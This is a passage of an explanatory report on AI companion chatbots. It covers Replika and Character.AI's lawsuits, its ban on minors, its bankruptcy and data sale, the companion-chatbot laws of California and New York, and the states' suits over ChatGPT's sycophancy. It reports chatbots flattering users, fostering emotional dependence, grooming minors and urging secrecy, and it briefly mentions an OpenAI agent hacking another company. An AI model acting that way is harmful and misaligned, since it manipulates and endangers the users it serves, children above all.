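The Garante penalised Luka for failing to identify a legal basis for using people's data, having an inadequate privacy policy and lacking age checks. Its original order had mentioned emotionally vulnerable people, but Luka could meet all the regulator's 2025 demands without making any adult less dependent on Replika.

### What the complaints asked for

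In early 2023, some Replika customers complained about unwanted sexual advances, which anyone could recognise in a single message. Many more complained when their companions turned cold. Hardly anyone seems to have complained about becoming too attached while the companion was still affectionate. To attached users, the visible fault was the loss of the bond, so their complaints pushed Luka to restore it. The OECD's database of AI incidents, whose summaries are partly AI-generated, also recorded the removal as the harmful event, in *Emotional Harm After Replika AI Chatbot Removes Intimate Features* (2023).

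Luka's compromise was better than restoring erotic role-play for everyone. It spared existing users a painful break and kept new users from forming the same kind of sexual relationship with their companions. But new users could still form close friendships and romances with them, and could become just as dependent.

Luka also does not seem to have lost many customers for long. In the podcast interview, Kuyda said users tended to stay even when the company annoyed them. Luka reported 250,000 paying subscribers in March 2023, and *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts* (Kahn, 2023) gave Luka's July figure as 500,000. If both figures count the same thing, the number doubled within four months of the reversal.

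The users may have been right about their own interests. De Freitas and colleagues cite studies in which Replika users reported less loneliness and fewer suicidal thoughts, and an experiment in which AI companions reduced loneliness. Butterworth knew that Lily Rose was software, and his wife had agreed to the relationship. An adult in his position can reasonably say that neither OpenAI nor an Italian regulator knows better than he does what is good for him. Distress at losing a companion does not prove unhealthy dependence, since people also grieve for friends who were good for them.

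Denise Valenciano, a Replika user in San Diego, told New York Magazine for *The Man of Your Dreams* that her companion had helped her break free of a lifetime of toxic relationships. She had left her boyfriend and was "happily retired from human relationships". In an interview quoted in Futurism's *Just Married*, Kuyda said a bond with a chatbot was fine if it left a person happier in the long run, less lonely and more connected to other people. Valenciano's case is hard to judge by that standard, because she may well have been happier but had given up on at least some human connections.

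Attached users also disagreed about whether Luka should have left Replika alone. Richard, a user quoted in *replika your money or your wife*, fell into a deep depression after losing his companion. But he had come to think of Replika as a "psychoactive product that is highly addictive", and doubted that the original version had ever been safe.

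## Character.AI, from the first lawsuit to bankruptcy

Luka gave its existing customers their old companions back, but in November 2025 Character.AI ended the conversations its youngest users had come for. By then the company had faced a lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old boy for more than a year, and within another year it was bankrupt. The bankruptcy made its accounts partly public, so outsiders can now check how much money a companion app made from the long hours people spent on it.

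### Conversation as the product

Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021, and its site opened the following year. Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* explains that anyone can create a character by choosing details such as a name, voice, description and greeting, then publish it for others to talk to. Ta Nea's *Character.AI* (2026) mentions imitations of Socrates and Hamlet, language practice and rehearsals for job interviews. The characters stay in role and, according to Origo's *Gyerekek halálával is összefüggésbe hozták, most csődbe ment az AI-cég* (2026), sometimes describe their own feelings, facial expressions and movements.

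OpenAI could remove the extra flattery from GPT-4o and still have a working assistant. Character.AI could not remove attachment in the same way, because it was selling the things that cause it: characters that stay much the same from day to day and conversations with no natural end. Harm was not inevitable, since many users only wanted to write stories or joke with a cartoon villain. But the company had no earlier version to go back to that offered unlimited conversation with a character without the risk of attachment.

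Investors saw the long conversations as an advantage. In a March 2023 post quoted in Futurism's *Billion-Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI*, Sarah Wang, an Andreessen Horowitz partner who sat on Character.AI's board, praised companies that could build a "magical data feedback loop" by using people's engagement to improve the model. A company that improves its model this way risks repeating OpenAI's mistake with thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Character.AI later stopped building its own models from scratch and adapted freely available ones, so this loop may have mattered less by the time of the lawsuits.

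Character.AI's active users spent an average of two hours a day talking to its chatbots, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. Some may have spent much longer.

Character.AI marketed the app as safe from the age of 13. In a complaint filed in January 2026, the Kentucky Attorney General alleged that the characters enticed children and put engagement ahead of their wellbeing. The complaint cited chatbots based on Paw Patrol, Bluey and Sesame Street. These programmes are mostly for children far younger than 13. The company told reporters in 2025 that about 10% of its users were minors, but this counted only people who had given an age under 18 (Origo, *Végleg kitiltja a tiniket a népszerű MI chatbot*, 2025).

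Published figures for the number of users range from 12 million to 200 million, mainly because they count different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 200 million | Registered accounts at the app's peak |
| More than 20 million | People using the app each month at its peak, including autumn 2025 |
| About 12 million | People using it each month in 2026, from the bankruptcy papers |
| More than 21 million | US accounts whose data the company held when it put itself up for sale |
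| More than 2.1 million | Those US accounts with a stated age under 18 |

The 21 million US accounts must include many inactive ones, since only 12 million people worldwide were still active. Some reports from October 2026, including the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai’s assets*, still gave more than 20 million monthly users, which is probably the older figure. One US account in ten has a stated age under 18, which matches the company's 10%, but children who gave a false adult date of birth count as adults in both figures.

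### The Garcia case

Sewell Setzer III, who lived in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. On 22 October 2024, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet, in the federal court for the Middle District of Florida (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, number 6:24-cv-01903).

According to the lawsuit, Sewell felt he had fallen in love with a chatbot named after Daenerys Targaryen, a character in Game of Thrones. Garcia alleged that when he expressed suicidal thoughts, the company neither told her nor offered him help. She also alleged that its product was negligent and reckless and had abused him emotionally and sexually, Futurism reported.

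The allegations cover both individual shocking messages and a bond that grew over time. Character.AI could in principle have addressed the messages without changing the bond.

Character.AI's early safety measures mostly followed this approach. They included mental health warnings, which Origo mentions, and content filters. Neither does much for a teenager who spends every evening talking pleasantly with a character he loves.

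The measures did not reliably fix the visible faults either. After Garcia sued, Futurism investigated the platform several times and found characters, open to minors, that behaved like sexual predators grooming the user. These findings count against the idea that companies quickly fix faults people can see. A single message from such a character would have appalled almost anyone, but the conversations were private, and often the child was the only person reading them. Users had happily posted GPT-4o's flattery for others to laugh at, but someone who is frightened, ashamed or enjoying a message may not report it, even when the fault is obvious.

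Character.AI asked the court to dismiss Garcia's case, arguing that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred it. In May 2025 the judge refused and let most of the claims proceed. At this stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides whether the claims would be legally valid, so the ruling did not establish that a chatbot had contributed to Sewell's death. But the company lost its best chance of ending the case early.

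Garcia's case never went to trial. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle it and several others, which families had brought in Florida, Colorado, Texas and New York. In October CNA reported preliminary settlements with five families. Because of the settlements, no court has decided whether Character.AI or Google was liable for Sewell's death or for harm to any of the other children. Nor has any court tested how much a bond with a chatbot contributes to a suicide, compared with everything else in a teenager's life.

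### The ban on open-ended chat for minors

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November. The announcement came 372 days after Garcia sued and about 20 months after Sewell died.

Character.AI first limited minors to two hours of chat a day, then lowered the limit over the weeks before the deadline. After the deadline, minors could still read their old conversations, and the company promised them tools for making videos and stories with characters. This was gentler than Luka's change to Replika, which came without warning, but minors still had only a month to prepare for the end of a friendship.

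Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI gave regulators' questions about what teenagers might encounter in its chats as one reason for its ban on children. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) also pointed to growing pressure from lawmakers and many lawsuits. Karandeep Anand, who had become chief executive earlier that year, presented the ban as a painful decision that set an example for the industry. Origo called the ban a capitulation and thought young users were no longer worth the business risk.

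A company spokesperson later said that it had gone "much further than the law requires" (WKMS, *Kentucky AG’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth*, 2026). This is fair, since the company announced the ban before any court had ordered it, but legal pressure may still have influenced the decision. With several families' lawsuits pending, the company had a strong reason to prevent new claims, and changing nothing would have looked much worse to a jury.

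At Character.AI the demand for change came from parents, lawyers and officials, most of whom did not use the app. Customers do not seem to have pushed for the ban, and Anand predicted that "some users will churn", according to Coinlive's *Character.AI Faces User Backlash After Viral Deletion Prompt Sparks Mass Departures*. At OpenAI, users' complaints had pushed the company towards the safer model in April 2025.

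The ban went much further than a content filter. If the company enforced it, a teenager could no longer spend two hours a night talking with a character, however innocent the conversation. It is one of the few changes by any company that addressed attachment as well as shocking messages. It also ended many harmless conversations, along with any comfort or writing practice some teenagers had found in the app.

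### Did the age checks work?

A ban for minors protects only those the company recognises as minors. Character.AI introduced an age-assurance system alongside its ban, and applied the restrictions to anyone who had stated an age under 18 or whom its software classified as under 18.

There is no good public measure of how many children this system missed. The most detailed test came from the office of New York's attorney general, Letitia James. Using accounts registered to children aged 12 to 15, her staff recorded 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours, or about one every four and a half minutes. Ryan reports in *Character.AI Could Sell Millions of Private Chats* that the company disputed the attorney general's account of its safety practices.

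The New York result is alarming, but the testers had told the app that they were children, so they learned how it treated known minors, not whether it could catch a 14-year-old posing as an adult. The published summaries also do not include the test's date, which affects what the result means. If the test took place before the ban, it would show that the content filters for teenagers were poor. If it took place afterward, the ban itself would have failed, because accounts like these should not have had open-ended chat.

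The states that investigated Character.AI listed weak age verification among their findings, according to UA.News' *40 US state attorneys general demand data protections from Character.AI*. Alaska Native News' *Acting Attorney General Cori Mills Helps Secure Privacy Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* reports that Mills, Alaska's acting attorney general, called the company's limits on minors voluntary and incomplete, and warned that children could get around them or a new owner could reverse them. These officials were in a dispute with the company, so their statements are not proof. But Mills' point about reversal is hard to answer, because the limits were voluntary and could be lifted.

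The ban may also have been narrower than many headlines implied. In January 2026 the spokesperson described it as covering users under 18 "in the U.S.", and Coinlive had said it would start there. Infobae reports that more than half of the app's downloads come from developing economies, especially in Asia, Africa and Latin America.

Adults kept the open-ended chat. In October 2026, almost a year after the ban, the average active user was still spending two hours a day on the app. Character.AI had changed the service for adults, but mainly to save or make money. In May 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* described a revolt over advertisements, usage limits, a smaller choice of models and frustrating safety restrictions. The reporter had never seen a group of users so uniformly upset. Like many Replika customers in 2023, they complained that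 the company had spoiled their conversations.

### What two hours a day earned

Character.AI was losing between $8 million and $9 million a month when it applied for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026, even though millions of people were spending two hours a day on its product. Companies have a strong reason not to discourage attachment if it is very profitable, but Character.AI is not a good example of such profits.

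From January to August 2026 the company spent $56.1 million on computing, or about $7 million a month, and $19.7 million on pay and benefits. Its monthly revenue peaked in August at $5.3 million, according to Business Today's *Character.AI bankruptcy explained*. Subscriptions brought in $2.8 million of this and advertisements $2.5 million. Assuming a subscription cost $10 a month, about 280,000 people were paying, or a little over 2% of monthly users.

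Finance.ua's *Первый громкий крах ИИ-стартапа. Почему Character. ai продают* cites a calculation that Character.AI earned about 44 cents per active user in August and spent 58 cents per user on computing. A rougher comparison is possible for 2025. Shortly before the ban, *Character.AI Weighs Sale or New Funding Amid Legal and Cost Pressures* reported that the company was projecting $50 million in annual revenue from 20 million monthly users. Its computing bill that year was about $10 million a month, according to Spider's Web's *Serwery pożarły ich żywcem. Upadek, który obnaża brutalną prawdę o biznesie AI* (2026).

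| | 2025, before the ban | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | 20 million | 12 million |
| Monthly revenue | $4.2 million (projected) | $5.3 million |
| Monthly computing cost | $10 million | $7 million (average since January) |
| Revenue per user | 21 cents | 44 cents |
| Computing cost per user | 50 cents | 58 cents |

In both years, the typical user cost more to serve than they brought in, even before staff and legal costs. Long conversations were part of the problem because each reply uses computing power. A subscriber who chats for four hours a day costs far more than one who chats for ten minutes, but both pay the same fee. Playtech's *Character.AI a ajuns în faliment, iar cifrele din acte sunt un avertisment* makes this point about the app's hours-long conversations.

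Character.AI therefore did not always have a financial reason to encourage more use. It imposed usage limits while it was trying to cut its losses, and such limits might even help people who chatted compulsively. Advertising, however, gave the company a reason to encourage longer use, because people who stay longer can see more advertisements. It introduced advertisements in mid-2025, and a year later they supplied almost half of its revenue. An extra hour of conversation was probably worth more to Character.AI in 2026 than in 2024, though it may still have cost more than it earned.

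#### The effect of the ban

The number of monthly users fell from about 20 million in autumn 2025 to 12 million a year later. The ban cannot easily explain the whole fall. If a tenth of the 20 million were minors, excluding all of them would have removed 2 million users, a quarter of the fall. The ban's share could be larger if many more teenagers had registered as adults and the new checks caught them. Adults also had reasons to leave, including the advertisements, the limits and the cheaper models. The 20 million figure is also rounded and may come from a particularly good month.

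Revenue rose during 2026 despite the ban, which suggests that teenagers had supplied little of the income. The rise does not show that the ban was good for business, since the company also began charging for extra features early that year. At the 2025 averages, 2 million minors would have brought in about $420,000 a month and cost $1 million in computing, so excluding them would have saved the company almost $600,000 a month.

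That estimate assumes that minors paid and chatted as much as everyone else. Teenagers seldom have credit cards, so they may have paid less, and the true saving could be larger. But Character.AI had been hoping to raise hundreds of millions of dollars from investors, who tend to value a large and growing audience even when it loses money, so the ban may have hurt its fundraising more than its monthly finances. Still, the lawsuits had made young users risky as well as unprofitable, so the company had little money to lose by giving them up.

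#### Computing costs or lawsuits?

Character.AI blamed its bankruptcy on legal expenses and the price of computing power and AI talent. Its chief executive at the time, Colin Adams, spoke of "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

The published figures allow a rough check. Revenue of $5.3 million and a loss of $8 million to $9 million imply total costs of $13.3 million to $14.3 million a month. Computing and staff account for about $9.5 million of this, which leaves roughly $4 million to $5 million for everything else. Suppose that all of the remainder went on lawyers and settlements, which is surely too high. Without any of it, the company would still have lost about $4 million a month. (The sum mixes revenue for August with average costs for eight months, so it is only approximate.)

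Legal pressure may have done more damage by deterring investors. Many AI companies lose money for years while investors cover the gap. According to Finance.ua, Character.AI approached 28 possible funders in 2026, received one offer and found it unworkable. The lawsuits would have put off some of them. The company's finances or the loss of its founders may have deterred others. Google had rehired both founders in 2024, in a deal that also gave it a licence to the company's technology for $2.7 billion.

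Disney also seems to have valued Character.AI's staff more than its audience. It hired 66 of the 86 employees and expects to pay them $180 million over three years, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to the technology and did not want the app or its users' data.

Character.AI is a poor example of a company making large profits from attachment, but its failure does not prove that attachment can't be profitable. Luka had reached half a million subscribers in 2023 by charging for the relationship itself, and the cost of running a good model keeps falling. Companies also act on what they expect to earn. Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023, and for the next two years its managers had good reason to think that the long hours people spent on the app would eventually be very profitable.

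### The sale and the children's accounts

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises a reorganisation or sale. Mint reported that the company hoped to use the process to settle all the legal claims against it together. Its creditors include Kentucky and Pennsylvania, which have sued it, and children who brought cases. Google is the largest unsecured creditor, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Gwiazda botów AI ogłasza upadłość. Disney wykłada pieniądze, ale aplikacja ma zniknąć*.

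The company asked the court for permission to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as the law allows, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A buyer could then run the same app without being liable for what the app did under its previous owner. People with claims would have to seek payment from the proceeds of the sale. The rule makes sense because few buyers would otherwise take on a bankrupt business, and creditors might get even less. But it also means the lawsuits do less to deter whoever runs the app next. William Tong, Connecticut's attorney general, called the sale "another guise to eviscerate legal liability and consumer protections".

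Most of the argument in court has been about the sale of users' conversations. The Oregon Attorney General's *AG on AI selling user conversations* (2026) sets out the objections of more than 40 states. The chats include children's accounts of self-harm and suicidal thoughts, often written to characters posing as therapists or doctors. The company stores them with users' profiles and IP addresses, and it also gave some users risk scores. Under the terms proposed in November, the buyer would not have had to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and could have resold the chats.

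Some characters had encouraged people to confide in them. One told a user, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me", according to Crowell & Moring's *Ambiguous Privacy Policy Compels Judge to Appoint Privacy Ombudsman in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Users who trusted such characters may have revealed far more than they would have typed into a search engine, so the bond created a possible harm to their privacy, separate from dependence.

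On 17 November the judge, Brendan Shannon, approved a privacy ombudsman to examine the sale, with the narrower role that the company had proposed instead of the broader one that the states wanted (Sullivan, 2026, *Character.AI Gets Ch. 11 Ombudsman To Protect Data Privacy*). The states also complained that the opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was anonymous and had existed for only one day when Character.AI selected it. A court filing then named the bidder's backer as an affiliate of Octave, an investment firm. On 24 November the judge said he would accept the bidder's $10 million offer (Russ, 2026, *Character.AI's Ch. 11 Bidder OK'd After Identity Revealed*).

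Smirks and Pangs won the auction, and Character.AI announced the result on 2 December. The price for the app, the brand and the models was $24.7 million in cash, and other benefits brought the total to about $32 million, CNA reported. The cash comes to about $2 per monthly user, or less than five months of revenue at the August rate. Disney won its licence for $20 million.

Character.AI also announced that the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. Adult users' chats would go to Smirks and Pangs so that those users could keep their characters and histories, and the company said the new owner would maintain its safety and privacy standards.

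The exclusion answers one of the states' main objections, and the states probably did much to bring it about. But like the ban, it covers only users the company knows to be minors. The accounts of teenagers who registered as adults, and whom the company's software missed, will go to the buyer with the rest.

Deleting every chat before the sale would protect adult users' privacy, but some of them would feel they had lost a companion. After the bankruptcy filing, users on Reddit worried about losing years of chats and characters, and one had conversations going back about two years, according to Tom's Guide's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy*. An exported copy would preserve the text, but the user couldn't continue the conversation. It might be fairer to ask each adult before giving the buyer anything, though people who had already left the app might never see the request.

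As of 5 December, the judge had not approved either sale. The court scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI hopes to complete both deals around 31 December, a day before new chatbot safety laws take effect in several states. On 3 December the attorneys general and the privacy ombudsman asked the judge to postpone the hearing by a week (Geoghegan, 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*). If the deal with Smirks and Pangs fails, a second bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the app. The company said in October that without a buyer it would close the service, which would end the adults' conversations as well.

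## Laws and state lawsuits aimed at attachment

When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, two states already had laws about companion chatbots in force. New York's took effect on 5 November 2025, and most of the duties in California's SB 243 began on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. The users who protested to OpenAI and Luka wanted less flattery or the return of a beloved chatbot, and probably few wanted reminders to take a break. Legislators and state attorneys general have sought such reminders, along with crisis procedures, protection for children and billions of dollars.

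### What the two laws require

The California Legislature's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers AI systems that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". It exempts some video game characters and simple voice assistants, as well as bots used only for practical purposes such as customer service. The technology site Built In says ChatGPT can be a companion, which seems right because people use it for much more than the exempt purposes.

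New York's law is narrower. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) describes an AI companion as a system that remembers past conversations, asks unprompted questions about the user's emotions and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. A system must do all three to be covered. The law also exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, and OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is one of these. A companion app might escape the law by dropping unprompted questions about users' emotions, but that could slightly reduce attachment, since such questions help to build a bond.

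| Duty | California | New York | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a crisis protocol | For all users | For all users | Suicide and self-harm |
| Tell users the chatbot is not human | If a reasonable person would be misled, and always for known minors | For all users, at the start (at most once a day) and every three hours | Deception |
| Remind users to take a break | For known minors, every three hours | No duty | Dependence |
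| Limit sexual content | For known minors | No duty | Sexual content |
| Warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | For all users | No duty | General risk to minors |
| Report crisis referrals to the state | Every year from July 2027 | No duty | Suicide and self-harm |

The break reminder is the duty most clearly aimed at dependence, but it is weak because it applies only to users the company knows are minors, and only after three hours of continuing conversation. Character.AI's average active user chats for two hours a day. A company would never have to show a reminder to a 15-year-old who did the same every night for a year.

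New York also requires notices telling adults that they are not talking to a human (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, 2025). But many attached users already know that. Travis Butterworth, who "married" his Replika companion, knew that she was software. Other users come to believe that their chatbot is conscious, but the notice doesn't contradict a chatbot's claim to be a sentient machine.

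Both laws are most detailed on suicide. California requires a protocol that keeps the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and refers users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. New York requires reasonable efforts to detect when users express such thoughts and to respond, including with a referral, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*. Referrals may not be enough, since Adam Raine received more than 100 by OpenAI's own count.

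The California Legislature's analysis, *SB 243* (2025), described the bill's purpose as addressing "emotional manipulation risks", particularly in chatbots' responses to suicidal thoughts. The law that passed focuses much more on suicidal thoughts than on emotional manipulation. It will require companies to count their crisis referrals and use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thinking, but not to measure how many users have become dependent.

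The two states also enforce their laws differently. In California, anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Someone who has slowly drifted away from friends might struggle to prove that a missing notice caused the injury. New York gives users no right to sue, according to the National Law Review's *New York Enacts Legislation Regulating Algorithmic Pricing and AI Companions*. Only the attorney general can act, and the New York State Senate's *Enforcement* (2025) sets the maximum penalty at $15,000 a day. A full year of violations would cost at most about $5.5 million, roughly what Character.AI earned in August 2026.

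### A bill against the bond itself

The New York State Senate bill *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) would go much further. The chatbot features it would ban for minors include "flattery or sycophancy", implying a personal relationship with the user, claiming human emotions, and encouraging secrecy or isolation. The bill covers any generative chatbot that gives continuing, adaptive responses, apart from narrow business tools, so it would probably apply to ChatGPT. The penalty would be up to $25,000 per violation.

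The bill would also stop a chatbot from using personal information that a minor had shared in an earlier session or more than 12 hours before. For example, a chatbot could not ask on Tuesday whether school had gone better than it did on Monday. This would make it much harder for minors to grow attached to a companion, because it could not draw on what they had told it the day before. But the ban also covers information about the user's mental health. Read literally, it would prevent a chatbot from taking account of a teenager's suicidal remarks from the week before, or from detecting that he had mentioned turning down friends on six evenings in a row.

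### Federal inquiries and proposals

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about companion chatbots. The FTC asked how they tested for harm to children and how they made money from users' engagement, information that customers have no way to get. However, the FTC issued the orders under a power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, and it did not require any company to change its product.

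Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. For children, it would end the companionship, as Character.AI's ban did. A year later, Congress had still not agreed on national rules. Kris Kobach, the attorney general of Kansas, said that members had submitted more than 150 bills and that most had not received a committee vote, according to HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026). Kobach was explaining why he had gone to court instead, so he had reason to stress the delay.

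State officials had begun with letters. On 25 August 2025, 44 attorneys general warned technology companies about sexual and emotionally manipulative conversations with children. In December, 42 attorneys general treated flattery and attachment as parts of the same problem when they wrote to companies including OpenAI, Character.AI and Replika's maker about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that they also objected to chatbots that encourage unhealthy emotional dependence.

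### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

Ten states sued OpenAI in 2026 over harm to people who use ChatGPT. Florida sued first, on 1 June. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October, and Oregon on 17 November. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight October cases are separate, but the states share lawyers and the complaints contain large identical passages. The cases therefore should not count as eight independent investigations. California also sued, on 16 November, but over an incident in which an OpenAI agent hacked another company (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

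The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI made ChatGPT sycophantic by design to draw users into ever longer conversations, which gave the company more training data and helped it sell more expensive subscriptions. It also alleges that ChatGPT imitates empathy to replace human relationships, and that teenagers have become addicted.

Some of the evidence is weaker than the complaint suggests. The complaint cites a Drexel University study to show that teenagers are becoming unhealthily attached to AI "such as ChatGPT", but the teenagers studied used Character.AI, as AFP's *Florida sues OpenAI, CEO Altman over ChatGPT 'endangering kids, deceiving parents'* (2026) points out. The complaint also quotes OpenAI's admission on 29 April 2025 that the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", and applies it to the version that Adam Raine used. But OpenAI was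 describing HH, which it released after Adam had died. Altman's criticism of "the last couple of" updates would have been better evidence, because it also covered the earlier version.

To satisfy its customers, OpenAI explained the April failure in that post, and a year later a state used the explanation against it in court. A company that expects its explanations to be used this way may be less candid about its next mistake.

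Lambert's conversations with people who train models gave some reason to doubt that OpenAI made ChatGPT flattering on purpose, but Florida may not have to prove that it did. Under the state's consumer law, a violation is wilful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so the warnings from OpenAI's staff before it released HH could matter a good deal.

The October complaints make similar allegations. Arizona accuses OpenAI of concealing features that make ChatGPT "extraordinarily agreeable" and "uniquely sycophantic", and of pushing minors towards compulsive use, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*. Idaho's complaint, quoted in Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*, alleges that users' trust and dependence increased OpenAI's revenue. The Oregon Attorney General's *AG takes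 action against Open AI* (2026) accuses the company of "hooking kids into emotional dependence". Oregon's attorney general said no particular incident in the state led to the case.

The remedies are less specific about attachment than the allegations:

- Florida wants the court to stop the practices it lists as unfair, which include features that promote "compulsive, prolonged, and unhealthy use". It also wants warnings, parental consent before OpenAI collects data from children under 13, damages, and up to $10,000 per wilful violation.
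- The October states want changes to how ChatGPT treats young users, penalties, and the profits OpenAI made from young people who were harmed, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). They also want limits on AI models that can improve themselves, which has nothing to do with attachment.
- Oregon wants working protections for children, an end to misleading claims about safety, and at least $2.035 billion.

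No court has yet ruled on whether the allegations are true. A judge who sided with the states would still have to decide how agreeable a chatbot may be.

*Florida sues OpenAI, alleging it’s unsafe for children* (Gold, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply to the state that it had built protections for minors into ChatGPT, including age prediction and tools for parents. *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in October that 90% of teenage users turn to ChatGPT only for learning, skills or productivity, and that half of those who use it for conversation take a break when reminded. But ChatGPT had roughly 100 million weekly users under 18, so the other 10% could be about 10 million young people, and those who ignore the reminders may be the most dependent.

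OpenAI also asked for policies "that apply to the entire AI industry and not just one company", according to KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). This request is convenient for a defendant but also reasonable. When OpenAI's managers thought in October 2025 that a safer chatbot was driving users away, they had to worry about competitors with warmer chatbots. Unlike a lawsuit against one company, a law that binds every company removes some of that worry.

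### Did the pressure cause the changes?

Several product changes came soon after a legal step:

| Legal step | Product change |
|---|---|
| The Raines sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 | On 2 September OpenAI announced better responses to people in crisis and said parental controls were coming |
| California's governor signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and senators introduced the GUARD Act on 28 October | On 29 October Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors |
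| SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026 | In January OpenAI introduced software that estimates ChatGPT users' ages |

The dates alone are weak evidence that legal pressure caused the companies' changes. Character.AI can hardly have planned its ban in the one day after the GUARD Act appeared, and age-estimation software takes months to build. Newspaper reports of a death may also prompt a lawsuit, an official letter and a new safety feature within the same two weeks, without any of the three causing the others. OpenAI began showing break reminders in early August 2025, three weeks before the Raines sued and nearly five months before California's requirement to show them to minors took effect. But Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI had already been in the courts for nine months when the reminders began, so OpenAI could foresee that it might face legal pressure too.

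The companies' incentives and their own explanations are better evidence. Character.AI cited regulators' questions when it announced its ban. OpenAI needed the goodwill of the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversaw it and were discussing its plans to restructure. Newsmax's *AGs Warn OpenAI After Reports of Chatbot-Linked Deaths* (2025) reports that the attorneys general met OpenAI's lawyers in early September and then wrote that the recent deaths were "unacceptable". OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, replied that the company was fully committed to addressing their concerns. OpenAI had announced the parental controls three days before the letter, so the letter did not cause them, but the discussions gave the company a strong reason to deliver them.

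California's SB 243 imposes duties towards minors only when a company knows that a user is one, so a company that wanted to do the legal minimum might prefer not to know. By estimating ages, OpenAI probably took on more duties than it had to, perhaps because it was more worried about jury trials than about SB 243.

The changes that followed legal pressure mostly protected children and people in crisis. Lawyers can point to a 16-year-old's death or a message about self-harm, but an adult who has stopped answering friends' messages has a weaker case. Neither state's law gives companies much reason to identify such adults.

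### Speech, privacy and adult choice

Character.AI failed to get the Garcia case dismissed on free-speech grounds, but a free-speech challenge to a ban on flattery would be stronger. A state would have to decide when praising a student's essay becomes illegal, and companies might make chatbots curt with children to avoid breaking the law. Supporters of regulation can reply that a crisis protocol or a break reminder doesn't suppress any opinion, and that the states' fraud claims concern what OpenAI told parents about safety.

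Judges are likely to accept limits on sexual content for minors more readily than limits on a chatbot's expressions of affection. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children, but in 2025 it upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check visitors' ages. This gives legislators another reason to focus on content that anyone can recognise in a single message.

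Protecting minors also requires companies to determine which users are minors. An age check may require an identity document or a face scan, and the sale of Character.AI's chats shows that personal data can end up far from its original purpose. To reduce this risk, the New York bill would require companies to offer at least one method that needs no government document or keeps the user anonymous, and to delete the information immediately after the check.

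How much parents should see of their children's conversations is harder to settle. Florida objects in its complaint that parents cannot ask to see what their child has told ChatGPT. But a teenager may be confiding about those parents, and might tell nobody if they could read everything. OpenAI's parental controls alert parents when its system detects acute distress and otherwise leave conversations private. This seems a sensible compromise if the detection works. Oregon alleges that it does not, and that the teenage version of ChatGPT sent parents no alert when a young user asked about suicide or eating disorders.

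Both legislatures largely left adults free to choose. SB 243 requires a notice for adults who might be misled, a warning about minors and a crisis protocol, and New York's law adds only its regular notices. Altman has defended this freedom more broadly. Iowa's attorney general quoted him as saying that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's agency, and replied that the attorneys general refuse to accept that.

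An adult can reasonably claim the right to use a companion app that others think unhealthy. But choosing freely requires some idea of the risk, and new users have no way to know how many people like them were still glad of the app a year later. Legislators could leave the choice to adults but require companies to study dependence and publish the results, much as California will publish figures on crisis referrals.

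## What experiments show about flattery, attachment and what users notice

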